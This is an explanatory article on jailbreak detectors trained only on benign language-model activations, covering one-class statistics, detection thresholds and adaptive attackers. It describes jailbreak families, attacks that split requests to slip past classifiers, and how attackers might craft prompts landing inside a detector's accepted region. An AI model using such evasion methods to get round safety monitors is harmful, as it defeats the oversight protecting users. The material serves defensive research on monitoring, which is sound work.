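# Jailbreak detectors trained only on benign activations, and whether attackers can imitate benign inputs

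## What a benign-only jailbreak detector is, and the argument for it

A benign-only jailbreak detector monitors a language model's internal computations and raises an alarm when they look unlike those produced by a large sample of ordinary, harmless requests. Its training data contains no attacks. Statisticians call this kind of learning one-class classification, or novelty detection, and engineers used it to find faulty machines and break-ins on computer networks long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Its builders hope it will catch attacks that nobody has invented yet.

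### Jailbreaks and activations

Companies train their chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also covers tampering with a model's weights. But the detectors described above guard a model whose weights are intact against its users, so the jailbreaks they face are prompts.

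*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some pit the model's tendency to follow instructions against its safety training, for instance by demanding that the reply begin with an enthusiastic yes. Others put the request into a form that appeared in the model's general training but rarely in its safety training, such as Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits.

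Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, distinguish safe questions, bare harmful requests and jailbreaks by how a well-trained model usually responds. The model answers a safe question, refuses a bare question about hacking into a government database, and answers that same question once an attacker has reworked it into a jailbreak. Bare harmful requests are the easy case because the model mostly refuses them without help.

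The model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses the usual notation *h* for an activation, a point in *d*-dimensional space, at position *t* and layer *ℓ*. Llama-2-7B, a small open model that many of these studies use, has 32 layers and a *d* of 4,096, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers. Detectors keep only a small part of these, often the vector at the last token, because the attention mechanism can combine information from the whole prompt at that position.

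Activations have two advantages over the text itself. Reading them takes little extra compute, because the model computes them anyway. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AUROC* that activations may also keep a trace of harmful intent after an attacker has changed the wording. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can use them.

### From a score to a decision

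The detector reduces the activations to one number, the anomaly score *s(x)*, which increases as the prompt *x* departs from the training data. The operator then scores another set of benign prompts, the calibration data, and picks a threshold that a chosen share of them exceeds. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is just below the ten highest scores. The detector flags every prompt that scores above the threshold. The activations that score below it form the accepted region.

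The 1% false positive rate is guaranteed only for prompts like the calibration prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies a different type of detector, a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

Two rates measure a detector's performance. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a true-positive rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Many papers instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

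A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a low false-positive rate. Suppose there are 1,000 benign prompts and 100 attacks, and every attack scores higher than 980 of the benign prompts and lower than the other 20. The AUROC is 0.98. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is between the tenth and eleventh highest benign scores. All the attacks score below the twentieth, so the detector catches none of them. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it catches all 100.

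This happens with real detectors too. Tehabsim and colleagues tested Zhang and colleagues' detector on the open model Mistral-7B, using 500 prompts from one family of attacks. The AUROC was 0.981, but the detector caught only one of the 500 prompts when the threshold was set for 1% false positives. It caught all of them when the threshold was set for 5%.

Which of those two thresholds matters depends on the traffic. Benign requests vastly outnumber attacks on a public service, and a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million benign requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic system that flags 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests per million. They list its predecessor's 0.38% refusal rate among the things that had limited the earlier system's use. Academic results at a 5% false-positive rate, for which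 Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds, therefore reflect a flag rate a hundred times higher than the newer system's. A service can legitimately use a loose threshold only if it sends flagged requests to a slower, better check instead of refusing them. The first stage of an earlier version of the Anthropic system passed on about 10% of traffic this way.

The true-positive rate also counts attack prompts whether or not they would have worked, so a detector can score well by catching many attacks that would have failed. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

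### Three kinds of training data

Detectors that read activations differ most in their training data. A supervised probe is trained on labelled examples of what to block and what to allow, and in the fullest version the examples to block include jailbreaks. The usual probe is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts it into a probability of harm. Probes of this general type are already in use. Cunningham and colleagues train theirs on whole exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports work that informed the deployment of probes in Google's Gemini.

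An attack-free detector is trained on harmless requests and plainly harmful ones, but no jailbreaks. A benign-only detector is trained only on harmless requests. Both names describe the training data, not the algorithm. For example, Tehabsim and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, none of which were jailbreaks, so the probe is attack-free even though it is otherwise supervised.

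Papers often don't distinguish attack-free from benign-only detection, usually because the detector's last stage does learn from benign data alone. Liang and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, on safe inputs only. But the numbers it rebuilds are the outputs of classifiers they trained to tell safe questions from unsafe ones. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also trains an autoencoder on safe inputs, but describes each input by its similarity to a set of harmful concepts that GPT-4o wrote.

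A good test of whether a detector is benign-only is to remove every harmful example and see whether its score is still informative. Zhang and colleagues accurately advertise "zero jailbreak training data", and they fit their outlier model to benign prompts only, but the ranks it works on depend on malicious prompts too. At each layer, the method sorts 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious, by their distance from the new prompt and records the average position of the ten nearest benign ones. Tehabsim and colleagues give a formula for this average, which is 5.5 plus a term that counts how many malicious references come ahead of the benign ones. Without the malicious references, that term is zero, so the method returns 5.5 at every layer for every prompt and cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

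The detector in *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) counts as benign-only because it is fitted to about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. However, it uses the outputs of three separate text-encoding models, whereas an activation detector would use the activations of the guarded model itself.

Lists of plainly harmful requests are public, so a defender has little reason not to train an attack-free detector on them. But training on these requests helps the detector learn which departures from ordinary inputs are related to harm. A benign-only detector lacks that information, so the success of an attack-free detector is weak evidence that a benign-only one would succeed.

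### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack is a jailbreak made without regard to the detector. Researchers typically take such attacks from published collections, as Tehabsim and colleagues did. An adaptive attacker knows the detector, or can at least query it, and designs the input to evade it.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, and NIST treats attacks that take account of the defences as white-box. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may have query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST reports that recent methods for attacking image classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker querying a chatbot may learn less from each attempt, because a refusal may not reveal whether the model or the detector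 was responsible.

NIST places gray-box attackers between these extremes. They may, for instance, hold data distributed like the training data. Benign-only detectors seem vulnerable to such attackers because their training data are ordinary requests, which anyone can collect. Ganguly and colleagues took theirs from three public datasets. An attacker who could also run the model could probably build a reasonably good copy of such a detector without seeing the original.

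Testing against attackers with full knowledge of the detector is worthwhile because, as NIST notes, the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Even a test that adapts the attack to the detector can be too weak if little effort goes into the attack. The detector JBShield had a reported attack success rate of 0% on the model Llama-3-8B, even for an attack modified with the detector in mind. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) modified the attack differently and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations.

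### The argument in three premises

The first argument for leaving attacks out of the training data is that attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a classifier trained on the first month of data eventually became ineffective because later jailbreaks did not resemble the ones it had learned. Nian and colleagues add that nobody can collect a comprehensive set of unsafe inputs while attackers keep inventing new ones. Ganguly and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage because they need only one new kind of prompt, while defenders have to keep extending a catalogue of attacks. Training on labeled attacks also does not guarantee a low false alarm rate. The supervised probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

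If the catalogue of attacks is hopeless, the alternative is to describe what is normal and distrust the rest. As an argument for a security measure, this needs three premises:

1. Benign activations can be modelled well enough to keep false alarms rare.
2. Successful jailbreaks are atypical of benign activations.
3. An attacker cannot remove the atypicality without losing the harmful answer.

In support of the first premise, Ganguly and colleagues observe that legitimate requests vary on the surface but occupy a fairly concentrated region of their encoders' representation space. The difficulty is modelling that region well enough. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the detector may wrongly flag only one harmless request in 2,000, and it has seen the fewest examples of unusual requests. The training sample must also be free of jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* cautions that WildChat, a public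 log of real conversations, probably contains jailbreaks, and a detector trained on such a log may learn to accept some of them.

The second premise is an empirical claim, and it could hold for some families of attack and fail for others. Ganguly and colleagues state it more strongly, writing that adversarial prompts are out of distribution by definition because they must deviate from natural language to work. But a prompt is a jailbreak because of the answer it gets, which doesn't determine how the prompt looks or what activations it produces. A suffix of machine-optimised gibberish is obviously unusual, but a fluent, persuasive letter may not be.

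The third premise has some intuitive support, because a model has to work out what a harmful request is in order to answer it, so the harmful content must be present somewhere in the activations. But the detector's score need not depend on the part of the activations where that content sits. Derya and Sunar offer a more specific reason, based on their detector, which tracks a direction in activation space associated with refusal. To succeed, an attack must suppress the refusal signal while reproducing the pattern that harmless inputs show along the same direction. They expect these two aims to conflict, though they present this as a hypothesis to test and say that detectors working on raw activations create no such conflict. Their detector is attack-free but not benign-only, because it uses plainly harmful prompts, so even if the hypothesis is right, it does not necessarily apply to benign-only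 detectors.

The first two premises are enough for catching fixed attacks. If the detector models benign inputs well and existing jailbreaks fall outside that model, it will flag the jailbreaks and little else. Robustness also requires the third premise, which is much stronger. Let *H* be the set of prompts that draw out a harmful answer, and *A* the set of prompts whose activations land in the accepted region. Under the second premise, most known members of *H* are outside *A*. The third requires that *H* and *A* share no members, or none that an attacker has the resources to find. Flagging 99% of published jailbreaks would be little evidence for the third premise, because the people who wrote them were not looking for members of *A*.

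Because the third premise uses the word "afford", it also has a weaker version, in which evasion is possible but takes a lot of computing time or makes the model's answers much worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss in answer quality for two attacks designed to get past classifiers that read text. Both attacks split the request into pieces and disguised the reply. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues think attackers can probably find other attacks that reduce accuracy even less.

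## What one-class classification estimates

One-class classification estimates the smallest region that contains a chosen share of benign inputs. Without a limit on the region's size, a low false-positive rate would mean little, because a detector could achieve it by accepting every prompt.

### The smallest region that holds most benign inputs

Let *f* be the density of benign activations, meaning the probability per unit of volume around each point, and let α be the false-positive rate the operator will accept. The minimum-volume set is the region with the least volume that holds at least 1 − α of the benign distribution. If α is 1%, the region must hold at least 99% of benign activations.

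Under mild conditions, as *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (2025) sets out, this region consists of every point where the density reaches some cut-off *t*:

A = {x : f(x) ≥ t}

Statisticians call such a region a density level set. To see why it is the smallest, suppose a region included a sparse patch and left out a dense patch with the same total probability. The dense patch takes up less room, so swapping the sparse patch for the dense one would shrink the region without changing its share of benign inputs.

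Suppose, for example, that benign activations are two-dimensional and follow a standard Gaussian, centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The density depends only on the distance *r* from the centre, so the level sets are discs. The share of benign points farther out than *r* is e^(−r²/2). Setting that share, which is the false-positive rate, to 1% gives a threshold of r = √(2 ln 100), or about 3.03. The detector flags a point at (4, 0), which is 4 units from the centre, and accepts one at (2, 2), which is 2.83 units away. Only 1.8% of benign points are farther out than (2, 2), so a detector with a 2% false-positive rate would flag it.

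In this picture "low density" and "unusual" amount to the same thing, which stops being true in thousands of dimensions.

### The assumption about where attacks fall

Volume is a proxy for the defender's goal of catching attacks, and how good a proxy it is depends on where the attacks are.

If the defender knew the density of attacks, *g*, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would give the best test. Among tests that flag at most α of benign inputs, the one that catches the most attacks flags the points where g(x)/f(x) is highest. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) compares this to investing a limited budget of false alarms. Flagging a region uses up as much of the budget as the benign probability in that region, and catches as much of the attack probability as lies there. The defender should therefore flag the regions with the highest ratio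 of attack to benign probability first, and continue until the budget runs out.

A benign-only detector has no estimate of the attack density *g*. If attacks spread evenly over the relevant part of the space, *g* is constant, the ratio *g*/*f* is highest where the benign density *f* is lowest, and the best test flags exactly the points outside the minimum-volume set. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, state this assumption explicitly and derive from it the goal of minimising volume, but most people make it without noticing. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, point out that anyone who uses Gaussian mixture or nearest-neighbour density estimates to find anomalies is implicitly measuring density against a uniform distribution.

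The argument doesn't require attacks to be uniformly distributed, because the same region is optimal whenever *g*/*f* rises as *f* falls. In the two-dimensional example, attacks could follow a wider Gaussian with the same centre, since they would also become more common relative to benign inputs with distance from that centre. The argument fails when attacks cluster in a particular part of the space.

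Attacks might instead form a second round cloud, as wide as the benign one but centred on (2, 2). Flagging everything outside the disc of radius 3.03 catches about 49% of them. The Neyman–Pearson test for this case flags everything on the far side of a straight line, and catches about 69% at the same 1% false-positive rate. If the attack cloud's standard deviation shrinks to 0.05, the disc detector catches practically none of the attacks. A defender who knew about the cloud could flag a circle of radius 0.2 around (2, 2) and catch nearly all of them, with a false-positive rate of only 0.04%.

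"Uniform" also depends on the coordinates. Suppose a single positive number *x* describes each benign input, with density e^(−x). At α = 1%, the smallest region runs from 0 to about 4.6, and x = 0.001 has nearly the highest density. If we use the logarithm of *x* instead, the smallest region corresponds to values of *x* from about 0.009 to 6.6, so the detector flags 0.001 even though the benign inputs haven't changed. Stretching or rotating the whole space is harmless because it multiplies every volume by the same factor, but most of the steps between a prompt and a score don't do this. Moving to a different layer or rescaling every activation to length 1 changes which points count as outliers, so each of these choices is in effect a guess about attacks.

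Steinwart and colleagues make the guess explicit by turning the one-class problem into an ordinary two-class one. Give the benign samples one label, draw artificial samples from a reference distribution μ, give those the other label, and train a classifier to separate them. Let *q* be the benign density relative to μ. If benign samples carry a weight of *w* and artificial ones 1 − *w*, the probability that a sample at *x* is benign is

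w·q(x) / (w·q(x) + 1 − w)

This exceeds one half exactly when q(x) exceeds (1 − w)/w. The best classifier therefore recovers a level set of q, and the weight w determines which one. A benign-only detector of this kind is a two-class classifier with an artificial second class.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses real malicious inputs instead of an invented background. Its score is the distance to the benign examples minus the distance to the malicious ones, and the paper shows that this approximates the logarithm of g/f. Using real malicious inputs gives a better estimate of the ratio, provided that future attacks resemble the malicious training examples, but the detector is no longer trained only on benign data.

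### When an adversary chooses the outliers

Assuming that anomalies are uniformly distributed is reasonable for a jet engine, because engines fail in many ways and faults aren't designed to look like normal vibration. The assumption is less reasonable for jailbreaks, because an attacker may be trying to make them look like benign inputs.

Root, Saligrama and Qian (2016), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*, give a weaker justification for small regions that doesn't require attacks to be uniform. If the attack density never exceeds some constant *C*, the share of attacks that land in the accepted region is at most *C* times its volume. Shrinking the region lowers this upper bound on the miss rate, however the attacks are otherwise distributed. The disc in the example has an area of about 28.9. If the attack density is at most 0.001 everywhere, which requires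 attacks to spread over an area of at least 1,000, the detector misses no more than 2.9% of them. But if an attacker packs every attempt into an area of 10, the density is at least 0.1 somewhere. The bound is then at least 289%, so it doesn't limit the miss rate. The bound protects against attackers who scatter their attempts, but an adaptive attacker has no reason to scatter them.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson treat detection as a game in which the defender knows the benign distribution perfectly and commits to a rule, and the attacker then picks any distribution of attacks. A defender who uses a fixed accepted region catches nothing, because the attacker puts every attack inside it. A defender who may randomise can catch a fraction α of attacks by ignoring the input and flagging each request with probability α, and no rule can guarantee more. Collecting more benign data would not help in this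 game, because the defender already knows the benign distribution.

Their results are more favourable to low-density rejection when the attacker's options are limited in certain ways. Low-density rejection has the best worst case of any deterministic rule if the set of possible attack distributions is rich enough. Roughly, an attacker who can favour a common event over a rare one must also be able to favour the rare one at least as strongly. The attacker must also be able to swap equally common events. The set of all distributions meets these conditions, so low-density rejection is also optimal among deterministic rules against an unrestricted attacker, but only because they all score zero.

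Low-density rejection can catch fewer attacks than other rules when the attacker must stick to common events. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give an example with three events that benign users produce 6%, 9% and 85% of the time. With a false-positive budget of 10%, the defender can reject the first or the second, but not both. Low-density rejection picks the first because it is rarer. If attackers produce the three events 1%, 2% and 97% of the time, this catches 1% of attacks, while rejecting the second event would catch 2%. El-Yaniv and Nisenson think such an attacker is realistic, since an intruder who has watched legitimate users will try what usually works and may end up behaving more typically than those users do.

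Attackers of a language model have less freedom than this because they can't set its activations directly. They have to find a prompt that produces the activation they want and also draws out a harmful answer. Any robustness in a benign-only detector must come from that constraint, the third premise, because the statistics of benign inputs provide none.

### Estimators and the regions they accept

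In practice *f* is unknown, so the common methods replace it with a score that should rise as the density falls. The regions these methods accept differ a good deal.

**One-class support vector machine.** Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, adapted a standard two-class method to data with no labels. The method maps each of *n* training points into a new space with a function Φ and looks for a plane that separates most of them from the origin by the widest possible margin. Formally, it minimises

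½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here *w* is the direction perpendicular to the plane, ρ sets the plane's offset from the origin, and ξᵢ is the amount by which training point *i* falls short of it. The solution gives each training point a weight aᵢ, and the anomaly score of a new point is

s(x) = ρ − Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

The kernel *k* measures the similarity between two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ²), which equals 1 when the points are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The detector flags a new point if its score is positive, which means the point lies on the origin's side of the plane.

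The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, is an upper bound on the share of training points left outside the region and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors, the points that help define its boundary. Both bounds follow from the weights, which sum to 1 and can each be at most 1/(νn). With n = 1,000 training points and ν = 0.01, the largest possible weight is 0.1. Every training point on the wrong side of the plane has that maximum weight, so there can be at most ten of them. At least ten points must have some weight, or the total could not reach 1.

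Both bounds apply only to the training inputs, so ν is not a false-positive rate on new ones. The method also does not necessarily find the smallest region. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) shows an accepted region that clearly differs from the true minimum-volume set, although the score still follows the shape of the distribution's tail. That suggests using ν to fit the score and setting the threshold separately.

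With a Gaussian kernel, the accepted region is a smooth shape around the training data, possibly in several pieces. With no kernel, it is everything on one side of a plane and extends to infinity. Ganguly and colleagues describe each prompt by four statistics about its neighbours in each of three text encoders. They fit either a one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture to the resulting 12 numbers rather than to the embeddings themselves. They try five values of ν between 0.01 and 0.5.

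**Support vector data description.** Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, enclose the data in a ball instead of cutting it off with a plane. With centre *c* and radius *R*, the method minimises

R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The constant *C* sets the penalty for leaving a training point outside, and 1/(nC) plays the same role as ν. The score is the distance from the centre, so the accepted region is a ball, which fits data with a hollow or a gap poorly. In their 2001 paper, Tax and Duin use a banana-shaped cloud, where a ball has to include the empty space inside the curve.

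A Gaussian kernel fixes this and makes the method give the same solutions as the one-class support vector machine. The shape of the boundary then depends on the kernel width σ. A large σ produces the ball again, and a small one makes the boundary follow every detail of the sample. To choose σ and ν without real outliers, Tax and Duin scatter artificial ones around the data and estimate the region's volume by counting how many fall inside it. They needed 100,000 artificial outliers to get a reliable estimate for images of handwritten digits compressed to about 30 dimensions, whereas an activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096.

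**Mahalanobis distance.** This method fits a single Gaussian to the benign data, with mean *m* and covariance matrix Σ, and measures distance from the mean in units of the spread in each direction:

s(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m))

The accepted region is an ellipsoid, long in directions where benign inputs vary a lot and thin where they vary little. If the benign distribution is Gaussian, this ellipsoid is exactly the minimum-volume set. Correcting for spread can improve detection a great deal. When Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, plain distance from the mean gave an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944. That comparison used text embeddings and toxic comments rather than activations and jailbreaks.

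The covariance matrix is hard to estimate with few samples. Hua and colleagues fitted a benign-only version to 414 prompts. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 414 points can vary in at most 413 directions. In the remaining 3,683 the measured variance is zero, and the formula breaks down because it divides by that variance. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which blends the measured covariance *S* with a round one of the same average size:

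Σ = (1 − λ) S + λ (tr(S)/d) I

The term tr(S)/d is the average variance over all *d* dimensions, and *I* is the identity matrix. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which Hua and colleagues use for small datasets in their contrastive detector, estimates a suitable λ from the data. After shrinkage, each of the 3,683 empty directions has the same variance, λ times the average. So if an attack pushes the activation in one of those directions, the increase in the anomaly score depends on λ, not on anything the detector has learned about that direction.

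A single ellipsoid also covers the gaps between clusters. If coding questions form one group and recipes another, the space between them may be well inside the ellipsoid. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each group and scoring each input by the nearest one gives a union of ellipsoids instead. Hua and colleagues model inputs from different datasets this way.

**Distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour.** The score is a new point's distance to its *k*-th closest benign training point. With a threshold of *r*, the detector accepts a point if at least *k* training points lie within *r* of it. For *k* = 1, the accepted region is a union of balls of radius *r*, one around each training point. Larger values of *k* remove the balls around isolated points, which limits the damage from a few stray jailbreaks in the training data. The benign-only version that Hua and colleagues tested uses *k* = 3.

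Root and colleagues rank a new point's neighbour distance among those of the training points, and prove that the resulting region approaches the minimum-volume set as the sample becomes infinite, provided the density is smooth and *k* grows suitably with the sample. Convergence can be very slow in high dimensions, though. El-Yaniv and Nisenson cite a rate of (log n / n)^(1/d) for a different estimator of minimum-volume sets, based on decision trees. With a million samples that expression is about 0.33 in 10 dimensions and 0.997 in 4,096, so at that rate a million samples would barely improve the estimate in the larger space. The problem is probably less severe for activations, since benign prompts are unlikely to vary equally in all 4,096 directions. But the guarantee is useful in practice only to the extent that their variation is confined to fewer directions.

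**Isolation forest.** This method measures no distances. Each tree takes a small random sample of the benign data, typically 256 points, picks one coordinate at random and cuts the sample at a random value of it. It then repeats the process on each part until the points are alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Points far from the crowd tend to end up alone after few cuts. If *m(x)* is the average number of cuts needed to isolate *x* over all the trees, the score is

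s(x) = 2^(−m(x)/c)

where *c* is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 points. A point that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes 5 scores 0.71.

Each cut splits the data on a single coordinate, so the accepted region is made up of boxes aligned with the coordinate axes. Rotating the activations would change this region, which is a problem because the individual coordinates of an activation may not mean anything. A forest of 100 such trees also makes at most 25,500 cuts, or about six per coordinate on average for activations with 4,096 coordinates, so it may barely react to a large change in only a few of them.

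**Autoencoder reconstruction error.** Training an autoencoder on benign data alone should make it good at rebuilding benign inputs and bad at anything else. If *E* is the half of the network that compresses and *D* the half that rebuilds, the score is the squared error:

s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

The accepted region is a tube around the surface of points that the network can reproduce, and the formula doesn't limit how far the tube extends along that surface. For example, suppose a linear autoencoder, the simplest kind, is applied to the two-dimensional Gaussian from earlier and keeps only the horizontal coordinate. Its error is the square of the vertical coordinate, so at α = 1% it accepts everything within 2.58 units of the horizontal axis. It accepts (4, 0) and even (1000, 0), which the disc rejects, and flags (0, 3), which the disc accepts. The region has the correct false-positive rate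 but infinite volume, so it is far from a minimum-volume set. Networks with nonlinear layers usually behave less simply, but a low error still means only that the network can copy the input, which may lie where benign inputs are rare.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a decision with a known false-positive rate. The *n* calibration inputs must not be used to fit the score, because a fitted score usually makes its training data look too normal. With *k* = 1, for instance, each training point is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

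*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sorts the calibration scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With n = 199 calibration scores and α = 5%, the position is 200 × 0.95 = 190. The detector flags a new input if its score is above the 190th smallest calibration score.

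The guarantee follows from counting. Adding one new benign input to the 199 gives 200 scores. If the new input is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 200 is equally probable, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The detector flags it only if the rank is 191 or higher, which covers 10 of the 200 ranks, or 5%. Ties can only lower this rate. The result holds whatever the shape of the benign distribution, the number of dimensions or the quality of the score.

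The size of the calibration set limits how strict the threshold can be. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same rule as a p-value. With n calibration inputs, the p-value is the number that look at least as anomalous as the new input, plus 1, divided by n + 1. The detector flags inputs whose p-value is α or less. As *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) notes, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so with 199 calibration inputs the minimum is 0.5%. To reach the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's production system, an operator would need at least 1,999 calibration inputs. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score among them.

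A threshold that depends on one score varies by chance with the calibration set. Bates and colleagues stress that the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, whereas a real operator has one. With 199 inputs, the true false-positive rate falls between about 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of calibration sets. With 1,999 inputs and a target of 0.05%, more than a third of calibration sets give a true rate above the target, and one in twenty gives a rate about three times the target or higher. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter rule whose guarantee holds for, say, 90% or 95% of calibration sets, but it catches fewer outliers. A larger calibration set also helps, and ordinary requests are easy to collect.

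New benign prompts must be like the calibration prompts, or more precisely, exchangeable with them. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states exchangeability as an explicit assumption. A service no longer meets this condition when its users change their habits or start writing in a new language.

The guarantee covers only benign requests, so it would hold even if the anomaly score were a new random number for each request. Such a detector would flag 5% of benign requests, as intended, and only 5% of attacks.

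## Unlikely, atypical and harmful are different properties

The case for benign-only detectors depends on successful jailbreaks producing activations that are atypical of benign inputs. "Atypical" could mean that benign activations have low density at the jailbreak's activation, or that they almost never fall near it. In thousands of dimensions, an activation can meet one definition without meeting the other, and neither property makes a request harmful.

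### The densest point can be one that never occurs

A standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A sample's squared distance from the mean is the sum of 1,024 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so the sum is close to 1,024 and the distance is close to 32. About 99% of samples lie between 30.1 and 33.8 from the mean. Practically none lie near the mean, although the density there is about 10²²² times the density at a distance of 32.

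Almost no samples fall near the middle because it has so little volume. The density at a distance of 16 is 10¹⁶⁷ times the density at 32, but a ball of radius 16 has only 1/10³⁰⁸ of the volume of a ball of radius 32. The difference in volume outweighs the difference in density, so fewer than one sample in 10¹⁴¹ falls inside the smaller ball.

The region where samples do fall is the typical set, an idea from information theory. Call −log p(x) the surprise of a point *x*, so that rare points have a high surprise, and let *H* be the average surprise of samples from the distribution. A point belongs to the typical set if its own surprise is within some tolerance ε of *H*. For the Gaussian above, a point at distance *r* from the mean belongs if

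½ |1024 − r²| ≤ ε

With ε at about 58, this is the shell between 30.1 and 33.8. The mean is outside it because its surprise is too low. A rough equivalent in text is a prompt that repeats one word 500 times. A language model assigns a high probability to each repetition, so the text is very probable for its length, but hardly anyone sends it.

A detector that measures distance from the mean, as the Mahalanobis method does, accepts the mean itself, because the mean scores zero and the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate is about 33.6. The region around the mean contains almost no benign activations, but the minimum-volume criterion gives little reason to exclude it, since it makes up only about 1/10⁴⁹ of the accepted ball's volume.

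A two-sided test, which flags distances that are too small as well as those that are too large, catches a point at the mean but still looks only at distance. Suppose a sample has a squared distance of exactly 1,024 and one of its coordinates is 0. Move that coordinate to 10, which is ten standard deviations from the mean. A benign sample would reach that value less than once in 10²² draws, but the squared distance rises only to 1,124 and the distance to 33.5. Both the one-sided and the two-sided test accept the point, because ordinary variation in the other 1,023 coordinates can produce a distance that large.

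Text embeddings can have this shell-like shape. Ganguly and colleagues embedded 10,000 safe texts in 1,024 dimensions and found that the distances from their mean closely matched the Gaussian prediction, with 90% of the texts in a thin shell. This is decent evidence that the typical set is the right concept to use. But texts at these distances could be spread evenly around the shell or bunched in a few parts of it, and an attack could lie at the usual distance in a direction where there are no safe texts.

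### Outliers with a higher likelihood than the training data

In 2018, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues encountered the gap between density and typicality in image models (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*). They trained Glow, a neural network that computes an exact probability density for an image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then gave it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. Anyone using density to find outliers would expect the house numbers to get a low likelihood.

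A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training photographs. The usual unit is bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, which makes the density of an average house number roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so the gap wasn't due to a few unusual images. The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model and with other pairs of datasets, such as handwritten digits given to a model trained on clothing photographs. However, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood. When the CIFAR-10 model generated images, none looked like house numbers.

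*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) cautions against treating these failures as clear evidence that the networks were badly fitted, because even a simple multivariate Gaussian can reproduce them. With the Gaussian above, outliers with the same mean but half the spread would lie about 16 from the centre, where the density is 10¹⁶⁷ times that of an ordinary sample. A perfectly fitted model would still rank them as more likely than the data it was fitted to.

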